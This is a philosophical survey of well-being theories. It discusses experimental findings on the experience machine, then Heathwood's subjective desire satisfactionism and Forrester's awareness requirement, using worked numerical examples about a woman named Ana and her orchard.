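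Weijers's figures also suggest that status quo bias explains only part of the resistance to Nozick's machine. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the first Boris scenario than in Nozick's. He attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to giving the stranger a past spent partly in the machine and partly in reality. Only the last change isolates the status quo, though people may also be less attached to a stranger's status quo than to their own.

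Another problem is that participants don't always accept the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine ignored some part of his description, for example by worrying that it would break down. Of the 57 students left after excluding them, about 44 still refused. Philosophers don't seem much better at accepting the story. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality resisted or embellished it, compared with 39% of the laypeople who chose reality.

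When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel without putting them in a false world, so someone who values contact with reality has less reason to refuse it. The familiarity of pills may also explain part of the rise.

If hedonism is true, the machine is best for Boris because it is more enjoyable, yet 45% of participants chose reality for his sake. Rowland points out that the other 55% might also think reality is good for Boris, but less important than a great deal of pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose reality.

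That result is less decisive than it looks, because Boris would be equally happy either way. Suppose someone gives a probability *p* to the view that contact with reality is good in itself, and thinks it would add *v* to Boris's welfare if so. The expected gain from choosing reality is then *p* × *v*, which is positive even if *p* is 1%. If the machine offers extra pleasure worth *d*, reality is the better choice only when *p* × *v* is greater than *d*. So Rowland's participants could have chosen reality even if they were almost certain that hedonism is true. This is unlikely, since most wrote that reality matters in itself and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

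### What people say about the deceived man

The machine is a strange example, and Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, asked about a case closer to Kagan's businessman. As Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues describe it in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, a man is cheerful and satisfied, but only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after learning of the deception. For about two thirds of them, facts outside his mind made no difference to whether he was *happy*. Such facts mattered more to whether he was doing well or had a good or enviable life, but every rating still depended far more on his state of mind.

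So people seem to use "happy" mainly for how someone feels, and to count other things too when judging how well he is doing. An earlier survey by Haybron, described in *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), found a sharper distinction. Participants judged a badly deluded man happy but denied that he had well-being, whereas the later experiments suggest a difference of degree. Studies by Bronsteen and colleagues, which don't involve deception, also suggest that people count more than feelings. Happiness, fulfilled preferences and professional success all affected judgements of how well a painter's life had gone for him, and happiness had an especially strong effect. That effect gives mental-state theorists some support, but participants' judgements conflict with the view, held by most of these theorists, that facts outside the mind count for nothing in themselves.

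### Replies on behalf of mental-state theories

A mental-state theorist can accept these findings and argue that people are judging something other than well-being. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that morality distorts the comparison between a real life and an identical one in a machine, because only the real life contributes anything to the world. This is plausible for Molly and Polly, since Molly's friendships and work presumably helped people and Polly never met anyone. It is less plausible for the businessman, who could do the same work and support the same family in both of his lives. In his case, the moral objection is to how others treat him, and the version of Ana's case with the delayed photographs removes that objection. Anyone who still thinks Ana was worse off than she believed needs another explanation.

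Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, so even the preference for reality has hedonistic origins. That may be too strong as psychology, but even if it is right, how people came to want contact with reality doesn't settle whether having it is good for them. A child might learn to love music because her parents praised her for practising, and still come to love it for its own sake.

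A simpler reply is that nothing is missing from the businessman's life as he lives it. His family's contempt never spoils a dinner or keeps him awake. This reply doesn't explain why he seems worse off, but it has the advantage of treating him and the traveller alike. On this view, the relevant fact makes no difference to either of them because neither ever learns it. Heathwood's theory implies the same about the businessman, since it counts only what he believes he has.

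### The experience requirement

This reply relies on what Griffin calls the *experience requirement*, the claim that nothing makes a person better or worse off unless it affects her experience. Philosophers use the phrase in several ways. In a weak form, something can be good for a person only if it enters her experience, for example because she learns of it, but the good thing may still be a fact about the world. The strong form is a mental-state theory, on which only her experiences themselves are good or bad for her.

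The strong form has a consequence that the weak form doesn't. If only experience matters, two lives that feel exactly the same must be equally good. Writing *E* for how a life feels from the inside and *W* for how good it is for the person:

if *E*(*a*) = *E*(*b*), then *W*(*a*) = *W*(*b*).

The businessman is a counterexample to this if he is worse off when people deceive him. The weak form, however, is compatible with his being worse off. Suppose that his family's love is good for him only if he knows about it. In the first life, his family loves him and he knows it, so he gets the benefit. In the deceived life, he falsely believes that they love him, so he doesn't get the benefit, even though the two lives feel the same.

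A being may need a mind to have welfare at all, even if not every difference in its welfare is a difference in how it feels. A defender of the strong form might object that a stone can't be well or badly off, apparently because it has no experiences, and ask why welfare couldn't vary for stones if it can vary while experience stays the same. A desire theorist can easily answer that stones don't want anything.

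Hawkins describes but does not defend a view that uses the weak form, on which states of affairs are themselves good for people, but only if they know about them. She distinguishes this from a desire theory, on which fulfilling a person's desire is enough to benefit them, and from a theory on which the good is knowing the relevant facts about one's life. The table shows where Ana benefits under each view.

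| | Fulfilment is enough | Knowledge is enough | Fulfilment counts if known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchard is alive, and Ana knows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The orchard is alive, and Ana never knows | Yes | No | No |
| The orchard is dead, and Ana knows | No | Yes | No |
| The orchard is dead, and Ana never knows | No | No | No |

The view in the first column doesn't fit the usual reaction to the traveller, since it counts the fulfilment of his desire as a benefit even though he never hears about it. The views in the other two columns fit the usual reactions to both him and the businessman. But the middle view oddly implies that Ana benefits as much from learning that the orchard died as from learning that it survived, though a theory could count knowledge as one good among others. The Success Theory also fits both reactions, without an experience requirement, because the stranger's recovery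 is not about the traveller's own life. Unlike the view in the last column, it implies that the smuggled book's success benefits an author who never hears of it.

The deceived businessman seems worse off than a contented hermit who has no friends and no enemies. Neither has the benefit of knowing that people love him, but people also despise and exploit the businessman. If bad things, like good things, had to be known to count, this contempt couldn't harm him. One could instead require knowledge only for benefits. L. W. Sumner's theory, on which welfare is authentic happiness, has a similar asymmetry. Happiness is necessary for welfare, but it can be worth less than it seems if it depends on false information, so people can be worse off than they think but never better off. Truth-adjusted hedonism, on which pleasure in something false counts for less, also lowers the value of the businessman's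 happiness.

Parfit ends his discussion with a suggestion that might partly explain why ignorance should prevent benefits but not harms. The value of a whole may not be the sum of the values of its parts, so it could be good for someone to have knowledge or mutual love while strongly wanting it, even if having it or wanting it alone would have little or no value. The businessman has only the desire. This would explain why his happiness is worth less than he thinks, but not why secret contempt should be worse for him than having no friends.

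## Heathwood's theory that welfare is believing you have what you want

In 2006, Heathwood developed subjective desire satisfactionism (SDS), the theory that welfare consists in wanting something for its own sake while believing that one has it. If welfare depends only on what people believe they have, the deceived businessman and the traveller who never hears of the stranger's recovery pose no puzzle. On SDS, Ana is as well off when the caretaker fools her with old photographs as when the photographs are genuine.

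### The five clauses

The theory starts from two definitions. A *subjective desire satisfaction* occurs when a person wants some state of affairs for its own sake and believes, at the same time, that it obtains. A *subjective desire frustration* occurs when she wants it in this way but believes that it doesn't obtain. Heathwood then states SDS in five clauses, which come to this:

1. Each subjective satisfaction is good in itself for the person who has it.
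2. Each subjective frustration is bad in itself for her.
3. A satisfaction is worth as much as the desire is strong.
4. A frustration has the same size, with a minus sign.
5. To find how good a life is for the person living it, add up all of these values.

Suppose Ana has only three intrinsic desires. She wants the orchard to be alive, with a strength of 8, and believes that it is. She wants her brother to have forgiven her, with a strength of 5, and believes that he hasn't. She also wants an old schoolfriend to be well, with a strength of 6, but they lost touch years ago and she has no belief about it. Her total is

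8 − 5 + 0 = 3.

More generally,

*W* = *b*₁*s*₁ + *b*₂*s*₂ + …

where each *b* is +1 if she believes the desire is fulfilled, −1 if she believes it is not, and 0 if she has no belief. This is Lukas's formula for the unrestricted theory with beliefs in place of facts. On his theory, Ana's total could be as low as −19, if none of the three desires is fulfilled, or as high as 19, if all of them are. If the trees are dead, her brother is still angry and the friend is well, it is −8 − 5 + 6 = −7. On SDS, it is 3 whatever the facts are.

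Heathwood gives no rule for how duration affects welfare. Ana wants and believes things at particular times, so ten contented years should presumably count for more than one contented afternoon. Heathwood also treats belief as all or nothing, though he suggests in a note that a more confident belief might count for more. In *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, published online in 2020, he doubts a similar proposal for happiness, because someone who is only 51% confident that her team won is probably not even slightly happier for it.

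### From changing desires and remote desires to belief

Heathwood arrives at SDS by trying to repair the ordinary desire theory. One problem with that theory is that desires change, which led Richard Brandt to give it up. Suppose a man wants all his life to have rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday, but a week beforehand he comes to prefer easy listening. If lost desires still count, as Lukas holds, the theory seems to favour playing him rock and roll. But considering only present desires would also be a mistake. Someone who wants pushpin (a children's game) today, but will want poetry for the rest of his life, is better off with a permanent supply of poetry.

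Heathwood's first repair is to count a desire only if the person still wants the thing when they get it. This gives the right answer in both cases. SDS keeps a version of this requirement, since the desire and the belief have to occur at the same time. On his birthday the man wants easy listening, and the best way to make him believe he is hearing it is to play it.

His earlier desire still matters on SDS, but only while he has it. For decades, it was good for him to believe that rock and roll lay ahead. Heathwood finds this plausible because looking forward to something is good. It is less plausible that those decades of anticipation should count in full even though nobody ever plays the rock and roll. On SDS, his expectation would have been just as good for him if his children had secretly planned all along to hire a string quartet.

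SDS also avoids the problem of remote desires. The traveller never comes to believe that the stranger has recovered, so her recovery does him no good. The man who hopes that the number of atoms is prime gains nothing either, unless he comes to believe that it is. Unlike the Success Theory, SDS allows a supporter to benefit when she watches her team win. On SDS, a man can also benefit during his life from believing that his burial will go as he wishes, but nothing his family does afterwards can affect how well his life went. Heathwood adds that they may still have an obligation to respect his wishes, but not because doing so benefits him.

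These cases don't fully support SDS. The traveller's ignorance shows at most that belief is *necessary* for a benefit, whereas SDS makes it *sufficient* once the person has the desire. On SDS, a traveller who hears a false report of the stranger's recovery gains as much as if it were true, and one who hears a false report of her death is worse off even if she is in perfect health. Heathwood first says that a desire should count only if the person is *aware* that it is satisfied, which would require the stranger to have recovered. He explains in a note that he is starting with the simplest version, which requires only belief. The problem of remote desires therefore gives him a reason to add a condition to the desire theory, but no reason to drop the condition that the desire be fulfilled. His account of pleasure gives him a better argument for SDS.

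### Why SDS is also a form of hedonism

Hedonists often treat pleasure as a kind of sensation. But someone might not care for such sensations and want only peace and quiet. If she gets it and is delighted with her life, it is hard to believe that she is badly off. Heathwood follows Fred Feldman in thinking that the basic kind of pleasure is the attitude of being pleased *that* something is the case. The woman is pleased that it is quiet. A massage is pleasant because the person having it is pleased to be feeling the sensations it causes.

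Hedonism then becomes the theory that being pleased about something for its own sake is good for a person, being pained by something is bad for her, and intensity determines how good or bad each is. Each clause matches one in SDS, with pleasure replacing subjective satisfaction and pain replacing subjective frustration.

The next step is to say what it is to be pleased about something. According to Heathwood's motivational theory of pleasure,

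a person is pleased that *p*, for its own sake, if and only if she wants *p* for its own sake and at the same time believes that *p*.

The traveller wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but the traveller can't be pleased about a recovery he knows nothing of. So fulfilling a desire isn't enough for pleasure. It isn't necessary either, since Al Gore was delighted for a time at having won an election that he had in fact lost. Heathwood counts this as pleasure because a winner and a loser who both think they have won are in the same state of mind, and he uses "pleasure" to mean that state. Some people will object that nobody can be "pleased that he won" unless he did win, but Heathwood replies that this may only be a fact about the phrase.

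If Heathwood is right, hedonism and SDS are the same theory stated in different terms. Feeling satisfied would also be nothing more than believing you have something while still wanting it for its own sake. And since Gore's pleasure was real even though he hadn't won, anyone who thinks pleasure is what matters has a reason to require only the belief that a desire is fulfilled.

Heathwood explains pleasure in terms of desire, rather than the other way round, because nobody can be pleased that *p* without believing that *p*. He thinks that two separate attitudes could not be necessarily connected in this way, so belief must be part of pleasure, much as being male is part of being a bachelor. This is a fair argument that pleasure isn't a basic attitude. But it doesn't show that the other part is desire, so his account depends heavily on whether wanting and believing together amount to pleasure.

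### Wanting and believing without pleasure

Heathwood considers three everyday examples. He once craved Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, but hated them when he got some. He seems to have knowingly got what he wanted without being pleased, but he answers that the desire had gone by the time he tasted them, since he wanted to spit out the first mouthful. Another time, his wife unexpectedly massaged his shoulders while he was working. He enjoyed it without having wanted it beforehand, but he began to want it as soon as he felt it, and would have said yes if she had asked whether to continue. Finally, he flosses his teeth, wants to be flossing and knows that he is, but gets no pleasure from it. This desire is merely instrumental, because he flosses only for the sake of his teeth.

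These answers are convincing because each has some evidence besides the theory. For example, people who want to be tasting something don't spit it out. A real counterexample would need a person who wants something for its own sake, goes on wanting it, believes she has it, and isn't pleased.

Feldman came close to one in arguing against Wayne Davis, who had earlier explained happiness in terms of desire and belief. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees and wants not to be eaten by one, and she is certain that she won't be. On the 2006 version of SDS, this should do her a great deal of good, at least if the strength of a desire depends on what she would choose, because she would choose almost nothing over not being eaten. Yet she feels no joy, and overhearing the remark doesn't seem to have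 made her better off.

Heathwood accepts that the example refutes Davis's theory. He solves the problem by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, someone wants whatever she is disposed to try to bring about. In the affective sense, she wants only what genuinely appeals to her. Lois is disposed to avoid being eaten, but the possibility is too remote for her to feel anything about it. So if only affective desires count towards happiness, her certainty that she won't be eaten doesn't make her any happier.

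Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, thinks this is still not enough. He imagines Barbara, who is watching an unusual sport in a bar. She is depressed, though she doesn't know it, and the game gives her no pleasure. She still wants to watch it, and asks the bartender not to change the channel. Normally she would be mildly pleased when he agreed, but now she feels nothing. Her desire seems affective, in that it disposes her to feel pleasure, and the depression merely blocks the feeling. Heathwood could say that a desire is affective only if it *actually* produces pleasure whenever the person believes it is fulfilled, but Smithies points out that this risks making Heathwood's theory trivial.

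Barbara keeps watching in the hope that she will begin to enjoy it, which weakens the example by making watching look like a means to enjoyment, and so more like flossing. Ana's case is cleaner. Suppose she wants the orchard to be alive for its own sake and believes that it is, but is too worn out to enjoy the photographs. Heathwood treats affective desire as a basic notion and doesn't define it in terms of pleasure, so he can say that the orchard has temporarily stopped appealing to her without making that claim trivial.

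This is believable if she would shrug at a letter about blight, because then her desire probably has gone cold. But exhausted and depressed people are often numb to good news while bad news still upsets them. If the letter would make her cry, it is hard to maintain that she no longer cares in the affective sense. And if she does still care, she wants something, believes she has it, and isn't pleased. This is a serious problem for the claim that pleasure just is believed fulfilment. Defenders of SDS could drop that claim and keep SDS as a theory of welfare, but it would no longer be the same theory as hedonism, and they would have to decide whether the photographs benefit Ana when they don't please her.

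### The charge of ersatz well-being

The best-known objection to SDS is that it makes a false belief that you have what you want as good for you as a true one. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester takes this further. He says that, on SDS, it would be irrational for a person who wants to be better off to work at fulfilling a desire whenever it was easier to convince herself that it was already fulfilled.

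Suppose the trees are dying, and Ana knows it. She could save them, at the cost of frustrating other desires with a total strength of 5. Or she could visit a hypnotist, who would convince her that the trees are thriving and make her forget the visit, at a cost of 1. Her desire for the orchard to live has a strength of 8, and each method is certain to leave her believing that it lives. On SDS the results are

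- saving the trees: 8 − 5 = 3
- seeing the hypnotist: 8 − 1 = 7.

Ana also has a desire not to be deceived, but this doesn't help. After a successful session with the hypnotist, she believes that she isn't deceived, so this desire adds as much to her total welfare under that option as under the other.

Forrester adds that SDS ranks a desire that someone falsely believes is fulfilled (with a value of 8) above one that is fulfilled without her believing it (with a value of 0). On SDS, then, the safe policy is to work directly on one's beliefs, since people don't always notice when the world improves. He calls the result *ersatz well-being*. He argues that people who try to improve their lives mostly try to change the world, not their opinions about it.

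A defender of SDS could first reply that hypnotists like this don't exist. Most people can't choose what to believe, and a false belief about something important tends to cause trouble later, as it would if Ana planned to retire to the orchard or tried to sell some of the fruit. So fulfilling a desire will usually remain the best way of coming to believe that it is fulfilled. Forrester agrees that fulfillment and belief usually go together. But his objection concerns the cases in which they don't, and SDS has the same implications for those cases however rare they are.

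Ana could also be rational to save the trees even if SDS is true, because she wants the orchard to live, and SDS is a theory of what is good for her, not of what she has reason to do. People often rationally choose things that aren't best for themselves, as Hawkins might by refusing the experience machine. The objection should therefore be only that someone who cares solely about her own welfare ought to see the hypnotist if SDS is true. This conclusion is narrower than Forrester's, but many people will still find it hard to accept.

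Forrester also objects that SDS isn't a desire theory at all, because desire theorists agree that the *satisfaction* of desires benefits people. Heathwood admits that on his theory something can be good for a person although none of her desires is satisfied. He compares it to theories that count only what people would want if they were fully informed, which also allow this. The comparison is imperfect, since those theories still require the person to get something. But the label matters little, and Heathwood is happy to call the theory hedonism too. He does lose a common reason for preferring desire theories to hedonism, which is that they needn't approve of the experience machine.

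### Does a deceived life only lack dignity?

Heathwood holds that the life of someone who is deceived but contented can rank high in welfare. He thinks people judge such a life unfavourably because it ranks low on other scales, such as those for dignity, virtue and achievement.

This has some merit, because people do measure lives in several ways, and a question about how well someone's life is going can involve more than one of these measures. A man in the machine who believes he has written a great novel has achieved nothing, and a reader who finds his life wanting may be reacting to that. The businessman whose family laughs at him behind his back has lost some dignity, whether or not his welfare has suffered.

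The reply works less well when the question is what to want for someone else's sake. Suppose a mother can choose which of two men her daughter will marry. One will love her, and the other will despise her but pretend so well that she never suspects it. Her daughter will be equally happy with either. Almost any mother would choose the man who loves her, and would do so *for her daughter's sake*. She isn't trying to give her daughter a more admirable life, and being loved is hardly an achievement. Heathwood could answer that wanting something for a person's sake can include wanting her to have dignity, but he would then be using the other scales to explain much of what people usually expect welfare to explain.

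Ana's delayed photographs are another difficult case for Heathwood. If her life still went less well for her than she thought, the other scales don't explain why, since the case doesn't involve dignity or virtue. But her case is less convincing than the businessman's, as one would expect if Heathwood were partly right.

So the reply explains some of the reaction to deceived lives, though probably not all of it. It doesn't answer Forrester's objection, because even if Heathwood says that the hypnotist would leave Ana with a less dignified life, he still has to say that she would be better off.

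### Giving weight to truth

For readers who aren't persuaded, Heathwood offers a revised theory on which a subjective satisfaction is worth more if the person's belief that they have what they want is true. A deluded life would then be worse than a real life that felt the same. This is no longer a mental-state theory. Heathwood's main aim was to show that hedonism and the desire theory coincide, and they would still coincide if hedonists made the same change. He says he is convinced that mental-state theories are more defensible, but that he needn't take a stand for the purposes of the paper.

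He gives no formula for the revised theory. The simplest would multiply the value of a true satisfaction by some number *m* greater than 1. Ana's options then come to

- saving the trees: 8*m* − 5
- seeing the hypnotist: 8 − 1 = 7.

Saving the trees is better for her if *m* is more than 1.5. In general, for a desire of strength *s*, the illusion is still better for her whenever it spares her more than (*m* − 1)*s* in other frustrations. Giving extra weight to truth therefore reduces the number of cases in which self-deception is better for her, but only giving false satisfactions no value at all would eliminate them. A person would then benefit only if her desire is fulfilled and she believes it is.

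Heathwood's proposal also covers only satisfactions, so it leaves open whether Ana's grief should count for less if a cousin has wrongly told her that the trees are dead. People who want truth to matter may well disagree about this, because the grief seems bad enough even when it rests on a false belief.

### What Heathwood has defended since 2006

In his 2016 handbook chapter, Heathwood presents the 2006 solution to remote desires as one option among several and acknowledges a drawback. The solution implies that a man isn't harmed by his wife's affair if he never discovers it and it never affects anything else he cares about. If the affair does harm him, Heathwood says, the solution fails and the problem of remote desires remains unsolved.

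The chapter also contains a new argument for requiring awareness. Suppose a man has long wanted to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but hates the idea by the time the day comes. His past desire seems to give him no reason to jump. But if he would regret for years *not* having jumped, perhaps he should force himself to jump. This suggests that only desires about the present and past count. Heathwood tentatively explains this by saying that people can't yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future. But excluding desires about the future conflicts with his earlier view of the man who looked forward to rock and roll for decades. On that view, such desires count as soon as the person believes they will come true.

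In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) applies the distinction between affective and behavioural desires to welfare. In one of his examples, someone who badly wants the last slice of pizza tells a friend that she is full, and afterwards never wishes she had chosen differently. She got the outcome she most preferred, so a theory that counts behavioural desires implies that she acted in her own interest. But the slice was what appealed to her, so if only affective desires count, she made a real sacrifice. The same restriction implies that someone who is disposed to pursue goals but finds nothing appealing can't benefit from reaching them. Because of the father and the report card, Heathwood now also doubts that a desire must be intrinsic to count, and he thinks that restricting the theory to affective desires can serve the same purpose better.

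This paper is less clear about whether a false belief is still enough to benefit someone. In a note, Heathwood stands by his 2006 solution to remote desires. But he also says the desire theory is attractive partly because it avoids the experience-machine objection. He can't claim this advantage for SDS, though he could for a theory that also requires the desire to be fulfilled.

*Happiness and desire satisfaction* is more explicit. Its main subject is happiness, but at the end Heathwood says that the basic good for a person is the *subjective* satisfaction of an affective desire, and he doesn't require the person's belief that the desire is satisfied to be true. He thinks happiness and the pleasure of eating a cracker are both good because they are instances of subjective satisfaction, although the cracker needn't make anyone happier. In 2021, in a passage that Smithies quotes, he still held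 the motivational theory of pleasure. So he appears to have kept the central idea of SDS but changed his mind about which desires count.

Heathwood has also reconsidered what is bad for people. In 2006 he held that it is bad for someone to want something while believing she lacks it. In his later theory of happiness, a person is unhappy about something when she is averse to it and believes that it is so. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) compares the corresponding views of ill-being and argues that the one based on frustrated desire is more plausible than Kagan and others have thought. The choice between them affects Ana's total in the opening example. She wants her brother's forgiveness with a strength of 5 and believes she doesn't have it, so her total falls from 8 to 3 if frustration counts. If only aversion counts, and she would like to be forgiven but doesn't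 mind going without, her total is 8.

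## Requiring both fulfilment and knowledge of it

The simplest desire theory implies that the traveller benefits from a recovery he never hears about, and SDS implies that Ana benefits from old photographs of trees that have died. A theory can avoid both results by requiring that the desire be fulfilled and that the person know it is. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester defends a strong version of this view, on which a fulfilled desire benefits a person only while she is consciously aware that it is fulfilled. He leaves open whether fulfilment and awareness are enough, since some theorists will also want to exclude pointless or malicious desires.

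### From belief to conscious awareness

If Ana benefits from the orchard's survival only when she has some grasp of it, a theorist has to say what that grasp requires. From weakest to strongest, she might need to believe that the orchard is alive, have a true belief that it is, have a true belief held for good reason, know it, or be consciously aware of it. The case of the stranger's recovery is the usual argument for requiring belief, and Forrester uses his complaint about ersatz well-being to argue that the belief must be true.

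Forrester argues that a person must know that her desire is fulfilled, not just truly believe it. Most people have some fulfilled desires they don't know about, so if true belief were enough, a person could improve her life just by coming to believe that all her desires are fulfilled. Suppose the post has failed, and Ana talks herself into believing that the orchard is alive, that her brother has forgiven her and that her old schoolfriend is well. If two of these beliefs happen to be true, she gains from both, and if the false one does her no harm, she might as well be optimistic about everything. Forrester denies that wishful beliefs improve anyone's life, even when they turn out to be true.

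Requiring good reasons for a belief rules out wishful thinking but not luck. Forrester moves straight from true belief to knowledge and doesn't discuss true beliefs held for good reasons, so the example here is not his. Suppose the caretaker falls ill and sends last year's photographs so that Ana won't worry. Meanwhile a neighbour waters the trees, and they thrive. Ana has good reason to believe that the orchard is alive, and she is right, but she would have received the same photographs if the trees had died. Philosophers usually deny that such a belief is knowledge. Forrester requires the right kind of causal connection between the fact and the belief, and he thinks that this connection, whatever exactly it is, also makes a belief count as knowledge.

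It is hard to see why Ana gains nothing in this case, since the trees are alive and she is happy about it for good reasons. Forrester answers that her belief isn't reliable enough to secure her well-being. He admits he can defend this only by analogy with other views on which value depends partly on what could have happened. But people can have a good thing insecurely, as when someone's uninsured house keeps the rain out as well as an insured one would.

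The last step is from knowledge to awareness, by which Forrester means knowledge that is present in consciousness. He thinks that advanced computers and philosophical zombies (imaginary beings that are just like people but have no experiences) could perhaps know things and even have desires, yet nothing would be good or bad for them. A knowledge requirement wouldn't explain this. But a theorist could exclude zombies by saying that only conscious beings have welfare, without requiring them to have in mind every fact that benefits them. This weaker view avoids a problem with Forrester's requirement, which seems to imply that the orchard's survival does Ana no good while she is asleep or busy, although she knows that the trees are alive.

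### The twins, the deluded pessimist and the dollar

In one of Forrester's cases, the twins Ann and Beth have exactly the same desires, including a desire for their town to refurbish its park. The town is doing so, but only Ann is aware of it. Forrester has the intuition that Ann is better off, and he argues that only an awareness requirement can explain it. This is too strong, because Ann is presumably pleased about the park, so a hedonist could also explain the difference. The case would be better evidence if the twins felt the same and Ann still seemed better off.

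Forrester then considers an extreme case in which all of someone's desires are fulfilled, but she believes that none is, and every day is miserable for her. If fulfilment is all that matters, she is perfectly well off. Forrester thinks nobody could be so wrong about her own life. He compares her to someone who believes that all his desires are fulfilled when none is, and concludes that neither is well off.

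Almost everyone wants not to be miserable. If the person in the example does too, then her misery means that not all of her desires are fulfilled, and the simple desire theory doesn't imply that she is perfectly well off. One could add that she doesn't mind being miserable, but then it is harder to be sure how badly off she is. Her suffering alone, without her ignorance, may also explain why she seems badly off.

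Forrester's other argument is about what it is rational to do. Suppose someone offers Ana a dollar to forget that her desires are fulfilled. If only fulfilment matters, she should gladly accept, because the orchard will go on living and she will have an extra dollar. Forrester thinks this is clearly wrong, because she would be giving up nearly everything good in her life. On his view, it also makes sense for people to spend time and money finding out whether their desires are fulfilled, or to insure themselves against forgetting. This seems right, but an ordinary desire theorist can reply that Ana *wants* to know how the orchard is doing. Forgetting would frustrate that desire, which probably matters more to her than a dollar.

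### Wanting to know

The same reply works for the twins. If both want to know about the park, Ann has one more fulfilled desire than Beth, so no awareness requirement is needed to explain why she is better off. The reply also makes the deluded pessimist impossible, since her desires to know would be unfulfilled. Yu had already used the desire to know to explain the traveller's case, and supports the reply with Hawkins's remark that caring about something is partly caring what happens to it. Someone who didn't want to hear how the orchard was doing would probably not care much about it.

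Forrester objects that this explanation gives the wrong totals. He imagines two duplicates of Parfit in different worlds, each hoping that the number of atoms in his world is prime. It is prime in the first world but not in the second, and neither man ever finds out. If each wants the number to be prime with a strength of 10 and wants to know about it with a strength of 1, their totals are

- first Parfit: 10 − 1 = 9
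- second Parfit: −10 − 1 = −11.

With the strengths reversed, the totals are −9 and −11, which someone might mistake for equal. So the desire to know can hide the difference only if it is much stronger than the other desire, and Forrester thinks it rarely is. Yu had already conceded much of this. A person can care a lot about whether people flourish centuries from now but only a little about knowing whether they will. Yu's account then implies that their flourishing benefits her greatly, so Yu doesn't claim to have solved the problem of remote desires.

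Forrester's second objection is a dilemma. If every desire necessarily comes with a desire to know that it is fulfilled, then the desire to know comes with a further one, and so on without end. Forrester complains that nearly all of our well-being would then depend on what we know about our own knowledge. This doesn't follow if the desires get weaker. Suppose Ana wants the orchard to be alive with a strength of 8, to know that it is with a strength of 4, to know that she knows with a strength of 2, and so on. The desires to know add up to

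4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8,

which is no more than the original desire. If the orchard is alive and she has no news, her total is 8 − 8 = 0, and this is what people who deny that she benefits would expect. Forrester says that weakening the desires would make them too weak to explain the intuition, but at this rate they are strong enough. They still don't remove the difference between the two Parfits, since Ana's total would be −16 if the trees were dead.

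On the other side of the dilemma, Yu claims only that desires *usually* come with a desire to know. Forrester replies that there could then be creatures without any desires to know, and that dogs may be among them. In Forrester's example, a dog wants its owner to be home, and the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know that its owner is home, but it doesn't seem to benefit until it finds out. This is a good case, though the dog presumably also wants to see, smell and greet its owner. These desires don't require a concept of knowledge, and they are unfulfilled while the owner is in the bathroom.

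So the desire to know explains the twins and the dollar about as well as the awareness requirement does. It explains remote desires less well, because it reduces or hides the benefit of fulfilling them but cannot remove it.

### Why the timing matters

Forrester also requires the desire, its object and the awareness to occur at the same time. The most natural measure of how much someone benefits at a time is how strongly she wants the thing at that time. Someone who no longer wants it has a desire of strength zero, so she gets no benefit. Having the desire at one time and its object at another is not enough. Suppose a man wants snow throughout a dry autumn, then wants dry weather as soon as it snows. In a loose sense he has had everything he wanted, but he never had it while he wanted it.

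The awareness can come too late as well. In another of Forrester's cases, you want a friend to get a promotion, and she gets it without telling you. You then fall out so badly that you stop caring, and only later do you hear about the promotion. At no time did you both want it and know about it, so on Forrester's view it never did you any good. If his conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, the benefit at a time *t* is

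*b*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) if the person is aware at *t* that her desire is fulfilled, and 0 otherwise,

where *s*(*t*) is the strength of her desire at *t*.

Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, objects that desires about the past can benefit people too. Helen took up karaoke at university without caring whether she sang well. At fifty she takes singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. She did sing well, and Choo thinks this is good for her now, although the singing and the desire are decades apart. Forrester could reply that Helen wants it to be true that she sang well, and that this is true now. But he would still deny that she benefits unless she finds out, whereas Choo thinks she benefits anyway. Choo doesn't pursue this disagreement, setting Forrester's view aside as too different from the standard desire theory.

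### What exactly is good for Ana

When Ana knows that the orchard is alive, one can still ask which part of the situation is good for her. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, distinguishes two answers that desire theorists often conflate. On the *object view*, the orchard's being alive is what is good for her, and her desire explains why. On the *combo view*, what is good for her is the combination of her wanting the orchard to be alive and its being alive. The two views may well have the same implications for how well off everyone is.

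Van Weelden prefers the object view because it fits better with what people care about. If Ronnie goes to a party because he wants to dance, the dancing appeals to him. He would be unusual if he were drawn instead to a state of affairs that included his own desire. Similarly, Ana cares about trees, not about having a fulfilled desire concerning trees.

Forrester's view is a combo view on which the good consists of the living orchard, the desire and the awareness together. He follows the philosopher G. E. Moore in thinking that a thing's value can't depend on its relations to other things, so he won't say that the orchard's survival is good for Ana *on condition that* she knows about it. Someone who rejects Moore's principle could say that, and would get the same totals while still treating the orchard's survival itself as what is good for Ana.

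Moore's principle also separates Forrester from hedonists who want truth to matter. Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism still locates the good in the pleasure itself, and truth affects only how much that pleasure is worth. The reviewer of *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks that such adjustments abandon hedonism's guiding idea. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, also argues against adjusting hedonism to avoid the experience machine objection, starting from the claim that people always gain something at the times they feel pleasure.

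The right size of the adjustment is also unclear. In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, a thesis on what makes lives go badly, Mathison (2018) compares the deceived businessman with someone who is pleased to have finished nineteenth in a race when he really finished twentieth. The businessman's mistake should matter a lot and the runner's hardly at all, so the discount for falsehood can't be the same in every case.

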